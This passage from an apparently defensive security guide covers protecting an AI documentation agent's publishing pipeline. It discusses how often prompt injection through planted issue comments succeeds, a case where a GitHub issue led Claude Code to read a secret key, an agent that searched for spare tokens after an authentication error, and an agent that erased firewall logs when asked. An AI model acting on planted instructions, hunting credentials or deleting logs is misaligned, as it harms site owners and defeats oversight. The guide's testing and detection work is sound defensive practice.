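The case for review depends on the editor's catch rate. At 8%, the editor spends 730 hours a year to stop 0.12 events, and the company would do better to spend that time on stricter automatic checks. The faster route, which skips review, looks better the less the editor catches, because skipping review then lets few additional events through.

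If 1 run in 1,000 is attacked, the faster route adds nearly nine published events a year, or one for about every 60 hours it saves. A company attacked that often should close the route, at least until the attacks stop.

Neither rate has any bearing on the permission table, because correcting a page never requires the upload token.

### Repeated attempts

One determined attacker could use all 40 of a day's runs. If each comment has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance of at least one success that day is 18%, so the figure of 1.46 events a year applies only to years without such an attack.

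Real attempts may succeed less often than that. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, operating a computer through the screen without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. But in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the share of attempts that succeeded stayed about the same throughout, so the attackers as a group did not run out of ideas.

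The company can limit each account to one run a day and hold comments from new accounts until someone has glanced at them. Neither measure stops a patient attacker with several old accounts.

### Failures that arrive together

A planted text that works once will often work again. If each successful text affected ten runs, the average would still be 1.46 events a year, but the events would arrive in batches. Under direct publishing, the chance of any event in a year would fall to 14%, but a bad year would bring ten altered pages at once. An editor who sees ten similar changes in a morning might well notice the pattern, so there is a case for reading corrections in batches too.

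The safeguards can also fail together. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that transferred across 21 of the competition's 41 test behaviours and several families of models. Multiplying the failure rates of the drafting agent and an AI reviewer would therefore make the pipeline look much safer than it is. The same applies to the editor's failure rate, because the planted changes that reach publication will tend to look like sensible corrections.

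### Tired editors

An editor who reads everything would see about one planted change in 10,000 reviews, and it is hard to stay alert for something that may not appear all year. Most of the other changes would deserve approval. Among 33,596 pull requests by agents, maintainers merged 84% of those for documentation, the highest share for any kind of task, according to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) reports that 57 of 59 pull requests from one agent that updates documentation daily were merged.

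The protected branch can require an approval, but it can't ensure that the editor reads the change, and some editors will stop reading. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of a human review. People may have read some of those without leaving a record. But if the company's editor skipped that share and caught 80% of planted changes in the rest, about one planted change a year would be published instead of 0.29.

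Fatigue strengthens the case for the faster route. Suppose the editor catches 80% of planted changes in the first ten reviews of the day but only 40% in the next 30. If the editor reviews all 40 corrections in random order, the average catch rate is 50%, and 0.18 of the 0.37 events a year that could involve links or commands get through. If the editor reviews only the ten riskier corrections, the catch rate is 80% and only 0.07 events a year get through.

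## Testing the restrictions and responding when one fails

The documentation company's permission table protects its site only if the running system enforces it, and reading the settings is not enough to confirm that it does. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* described a gap in the GitHub integration for Claude Code. The integration could hide secrets from commands the agent ran, but not from the agent's separate tool for reading files. A GitHub issue from a stranger could lead the agent to read the key for the model with that tool, even though an owner who checked the settings would have seen the protection turned on.

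### Testing from the agent's position

An owner can find such gaps by making real requests from the agent's own sandbox, using the agent's identity. A short fixed script should make most of these requests. If the owner instead asks the agent to publish a page and it declines, the refusal shows how the model behaved that day, not whether it had permission to publish. A restriction passes only if the request reaches it and the restriction blocks it.

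As in the vault tests by Kenney and colleagues, every forbidden request needs a permitted one beside it, to rule out a broken connection.

| Power | What must work | What must not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The broker fetches data from an approved service | An unapproved server receives the credential |
| Credentials | The agent completes an ordinary task | The agent reads or sends a dummy credential left in its sandbox |
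| Code execution | "Check link" reports whether a page exists | A command that prints the date runs |
| Code execution in a sandbox | The project's own tests run | A program contacts an unlisted address or finds a file from the previous run |
| Publishing | A draft saves | A publish call with the agent's login succeeds |
| Publishing | The release job publishes an approved file to a test site | The job publishes the file after someone has changed one character |

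For the first test, the owner needs a server that records what it receives. The publish call should use a harmless page, since the page will go live if the restriction fails.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe systems that check permissions only at startup and then rely on a stale "allow" decision. To test for this, the owner can withdraw a permission while a job is running and check that a repeat of a request that worked a minute earlier now fails.

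### Dummy credentials

A dummy credential looks real but gives no useful access. The idea is older than AI agents. Rapid7's *Early Warning Detectors Using AWS Access Keys as Honeytokens* (2016) recommended leaving valid AWS keys with no permissions on computers and in repositories, where an intruder might find them. Any attempt to use one alerts the owner. In *Breach detection at scale with AWS honey tokens* (2018), Bourke and Grzelak considered AWS keys particularly good bait because attackers find them interesting.

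To test an agent, the owner can put a different dummy credential in each place where a real one might end up, such as an environment variable, a settings file and the home folder, so that an alert shows which one someone took. The owner should give the agent some ordinary tasks and some that fail with an authentication error, since such an error started the search for spare tokens that Anthropic described. Afterwards, the owner searches the agent's drafts, logs and outgoing requests for the dummy credentials.

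A search for the dummy key's exact text will miss it if the agent has encoded it, but the alert will still arrive if an outsider decodes the key and tries it. Neither method detects an agent that only reads the key, so the sandbox also has to record which files the agent opens.

This test depends on the model's behaviour, so it needs many runs. Even if the agent ignores the dummies in 100 runs, it could still take one in about 3% of runs. The owner can leave the dummies in place after the test as a permanent alarm.

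### When to repeat the tests

The scripted tests take little time, so the pipeline can run them whenever somebody changes a workflow, a permission or a connector. It should also run them weekly, because a hosting service may change its own rules, as GitHub did with its cache a month before Cline introduced its agent. A new model calls for repeating the tests with the dummy credentials, since it may take actions that the old one never did. A new tool needs its own tests. In Claude Code's GitHub integration, for example, a test of the command tool would have passed while the file-reading tool remained open.

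### What workflow scanners find and miss

A workflow scanner reads the files that define a pipeline's jobs and reports dangerous settings, such as unnecessary write access. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) ran nine scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies and inspected 54 of the workflows by hand to see which reports were right.

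Two scanners, zizmor and poutine, cover seven of the same kinds of weakness. In the hand-checked sample, zizmor found 59% of these weaknesses and poutine found 11%, but only 23% of zizmor's reports were correct, compared with 57% of poutine's. The sample contained only 71 such weaknesses and the scanners were 2025 versions, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the difference.

Fares and colleagues recommend starting with poutine and actionlint, a scanner that mainly catches errors in how a workflow is written. This makes sense for a company with thousands of workflows, where false alarms would take a lot of time. An owner with six workflows has time to check zizmor's false alarms and has more to lose from the problems poutine misses. Zizmor typically took about a tenth of a second per file, so speed is not an obstacle.

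General scanners do much worse on flaws that involve agents. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built for these flaws and run on 13,392 workflows that use AI. The researchers confirmed that an outsider could exploit 496 of the flaws it found. Four existing scanners each found between 66 and 78 of those. The comparison favours the new scanner, because it counts only flaws that scanner had found. The researchers also checked 400 reports that only the other scanners had made, and found 13 real flaws that theirs had missed.

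In 419 of the 496 cases, an agent's answer controls a later script, and the existing scanners mostly missed these. In the workflow that labelled issues for OpenAI's Codex, for example, the agent chose the labels and a separate job with write access applied them. A stranger could influence what that job did even if the agent had no write access. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the agent's answer against a fixed list before a script uses it. The owner can test this check by giving the script a label that is not on the list.

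They also suggest passing the agent only the issue's number and letting it fetch the text itself. A scanner that traces issue text into the agent's instructions may then find nothing, but the agent still reads text written by a stranger. Aikido's tests of Claude Code showed that fetching the text this way did not prevent attacks, so the tests in the running system are still necessary after a clean scan.

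### What to log

When something goes wrong, the owner has to find out what the agent did and who allowed it. Microsoft recommends recording the agent's identity, its role, the resource, the action, the time and the person it was acting for. Each log entry should also include an identifier linking the agent's request to the tool call and the resulting change. In a publishing pipeline, the log should also record who approved the change and the hash of the version that went live.

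For one correction, the log might show that "docs-agent", in the role "draft only", called "save draft" on the installation page at 14:02 in response to issue 318. The next entries would name the editor who approved the draft at 15:10 and give the hash of the file that the release job published at 16:00. If the hashes of the approved and published files differ, somebody changed the file between approval and publication.

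The log should include refused requests, which are often the first sign of trouble. Microsoft warns that a log of only the model's replies is useless for an investigation because it leaves out the tool calls and the decisions to allow them.

The agent must not be able to edit these logs. In one of the six agencies' scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both because its permissions allow it. An intruder can also erase evidence, as happened at LiteLLM, where the intruder deleted workflow records within minutes. The pipeline should therefore send each entry immediately to a separate account that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change or delete old ones.

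### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation is a signed record that ties a release to its source code and the job that built it. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the standard format can record who ran the build, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components that went into it.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) explains how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, avoids stored keys. The release job proves its identity to Sigstore much as it does in trusted publishing. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, the job signs the release, and the signature goes into a public log. On GitHub, the certificate names the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag.

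Someone who steals a registry token and uploads a package from their own computer cannot produce a record naming the project's release workflow. If every earlier version had such a record, a version without one is easy to notice. Cline now publishes this record with each version of its command-line program.

In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials to publish a total of 41 malicious releases. He then applied an optional setting in pnpm, a program for installing JavaScript packages, that refuses a version with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. It would have flagged 17 of the 41. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published such evidence, so the check helps only if a project starts publishing it before an attack.

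The setting also has a serious weakness, because it checks whether evidence exists but not whether it names the right project. Santos-Grueiro found that the attackers could have gotten 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it by adding evidence. For 13 of these, an attestation from the attackers' own repository would have been enough. Whoever checks an attestation should therefore confirm that it names the expected repository and workflow.

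A missing attestation does not prove an attack. Of 1,000 popular packages, 16 failed to install with the setting on, and 14 of those failures came from one security fix that a maintainer had published by hand.

The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so delaying installation by one day would have stopped more of them, 36 of the 41. The delay works only if someone else discovers the problem during that day, whereas an attestation can expose a bad release within seconds.

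An attestation cannot show that the source code was sound. If an agent writes a dangerous command and an editor approves it, the release will still have a valid attestation. The same is true if an intruder controls the release workflow, as in LiteLLM's October attack. Santos-Grueiro also counted 119 malicious versions that attackers published through projects' own trusted publishing, and pnpm's setting flagged none of them.

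Websites usually have no registry to store attestations, so their owners can save the hashes of the approved files and have a separate machine compare them with the live site every hour.

### Warning signs

Most of these signs have innocent explanations, but each is unusual enough in a small pipeline to justify stopping the agent while someone investigates.

| Warning sign | Innocent cause | Harmful cause |
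|---|---|---|
| A blocked connection to an unlisted address | A new link or package | A planted instruction to send data out |
| Someone uses a dummy credential | A colleague's secret scanner | A thief, or an agent looking for another token |
| Many refused requests after an error | A badly written tool | An agent trying to get around its limits |
| A release without its usual attestation | A maintainer published by hand | A stolen token |
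| Release jobs fail while loading the cache | A fault at the hosting service | Planted files |
| An outsider opens an issue, then closes and renames it within minutes | A mistaken report | Someone trying out a planted instruction |
| A gap in the logs | An interrupted connection | An intruder deleting records |

### How quickly others find a leaked credential

In 2024, Noah Pack, an intern at the SANS Internet Storm Center, deliberately published dummy AWS keys. In *What happens when you accidentally leak your AWS API keys?*, Pack (2024) reports that someone tried the keys on GitHub within minutes, while a key in the code of a shopping website went untested for three days. The experiment was tiny, and almost all the attempts on the GitHub keys came from one company, so those attempts may not have been attacks.

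Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) describes a larger test with 75 AWS keys, each in a private repository that the experimenter made public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The first attempt to use a key came after six minutes. The experimenter, who posts as peternovakdev, later clarified that most first attempts came after about eight minutes.

Other figures are measured from a point after the leak. CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that attackers usually tested AWS keys less than 90 seconds after collecting them from decoy AI servers. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents search GitHub for credentials and then use them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), an article sponsored by GitGuardian,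 adds that in one case an agent was downloading protected data five minutes after it began searching. The secret might have been public for much longer.

An owner should therefore assume that somebody has copied any credential that appears on GitHub, even if it was visible for only ten minutes.

Owners usually take far longer to react. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) examined about 10 million websites and found 1,748 credentials that still worked, including 20 GitHub tokens that could publish packages. The credentials had been public for 12 months on average. This probably overstates how long a typical leak lasts, because the study included only credentials that still worked and so missed those that owners had quickly revoked.

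The researchers then told the owners. Within 14 days, half of the credentials had disappeared from the websites, but only 26% had stopped working. After almost six months, 660 of the 1,175 that the researchers were tracking still worked. Many owners apparently thought that removing a key was enough, but anyone who has copied it can keep using it. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) examined 107 repositories that had deleted exposed credentials and found the same credentials in more than 50 independent copies.

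Even a security agency can be slow to revoke exposed credentials. In May 2026, a contractor's public repository exposed administrative AWS keys belonging to CISA, one of the six agencies that wrote the guidance on agents. The repository soon went offline, but the keys worked for another 48 hours, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Ayrey reports in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days* that the repository also contained a key that could change the agency's code on GitHub, and that it still worked two days after the news broke. CISA later cited the complexity of its systems and their interconnections, Krebs on Security reports. A publishing team can make revocation easier by giving each job its own credential, so that revoking one does not stop the other jobs.

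### The response in order

1. **Stop the agent.** Disable its workflow and cancel any running jobs. Do this before revoking its token, because an agent that loses access during a task may look for another way in. Save the logs and the sandbox's files if this takes only a few minutes.
2. **Revoke the credentials.** Include every credential that the agent's job could reach, along with those of any job that uses its files. Do not rely on anyone's memory of what a token permits. A firmware developer told Demir and colleagues that a leaked token could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access.
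3. **Confirm that the old credentials no longer work.** Keep a copy of each one for this test. From another computer, use it to make a harmless request, such as asking which account it belongs to, and make sure that the service rejects the credential. A timeout does not count. Cline skipped this test and left its stolen npm token active.
4. **Compare everything published with its source.** Start from the earliest date on which the intruder could have entered. Cline downloaded every npm package from the period, unpacked it and compared it file by file with the source code. It also matched each version of its VS Code extension to an authorised release job. A website's owner can rebuild the approved pages and compare them with the live ones, then check redirects, comments and user accounts separately.
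5. **Roll back.** Restore the last version that passed the comparison. If a version is already known to be malicious, take it down at once without waiting for step 4.
6. **Tell users.** Name the affected versions and dates, explain what the bad version did, and give instructions for removing it. Cline's notice included the commands for checking the installed version and uninstalling the extra program. If the investigation is still going on, say what remains unknown.
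7. **Remove the permission that made it possible.** Do this before restarting the agent or giving the pipeline new credentials, or the next intruder can take those too. Then add a test that would have caught the problem.

Microsoft recommends practising how to disable the agent, replace its credentials and undo its changes. For a simple drill, the owner can create a spare token that works only on a test site, tell a colleague that it has leaked, and time how long the site takes to refuse it. The colleague should not be the person who normally manages the credentials, because that person may be asleep or on holiday when a real token leaks.
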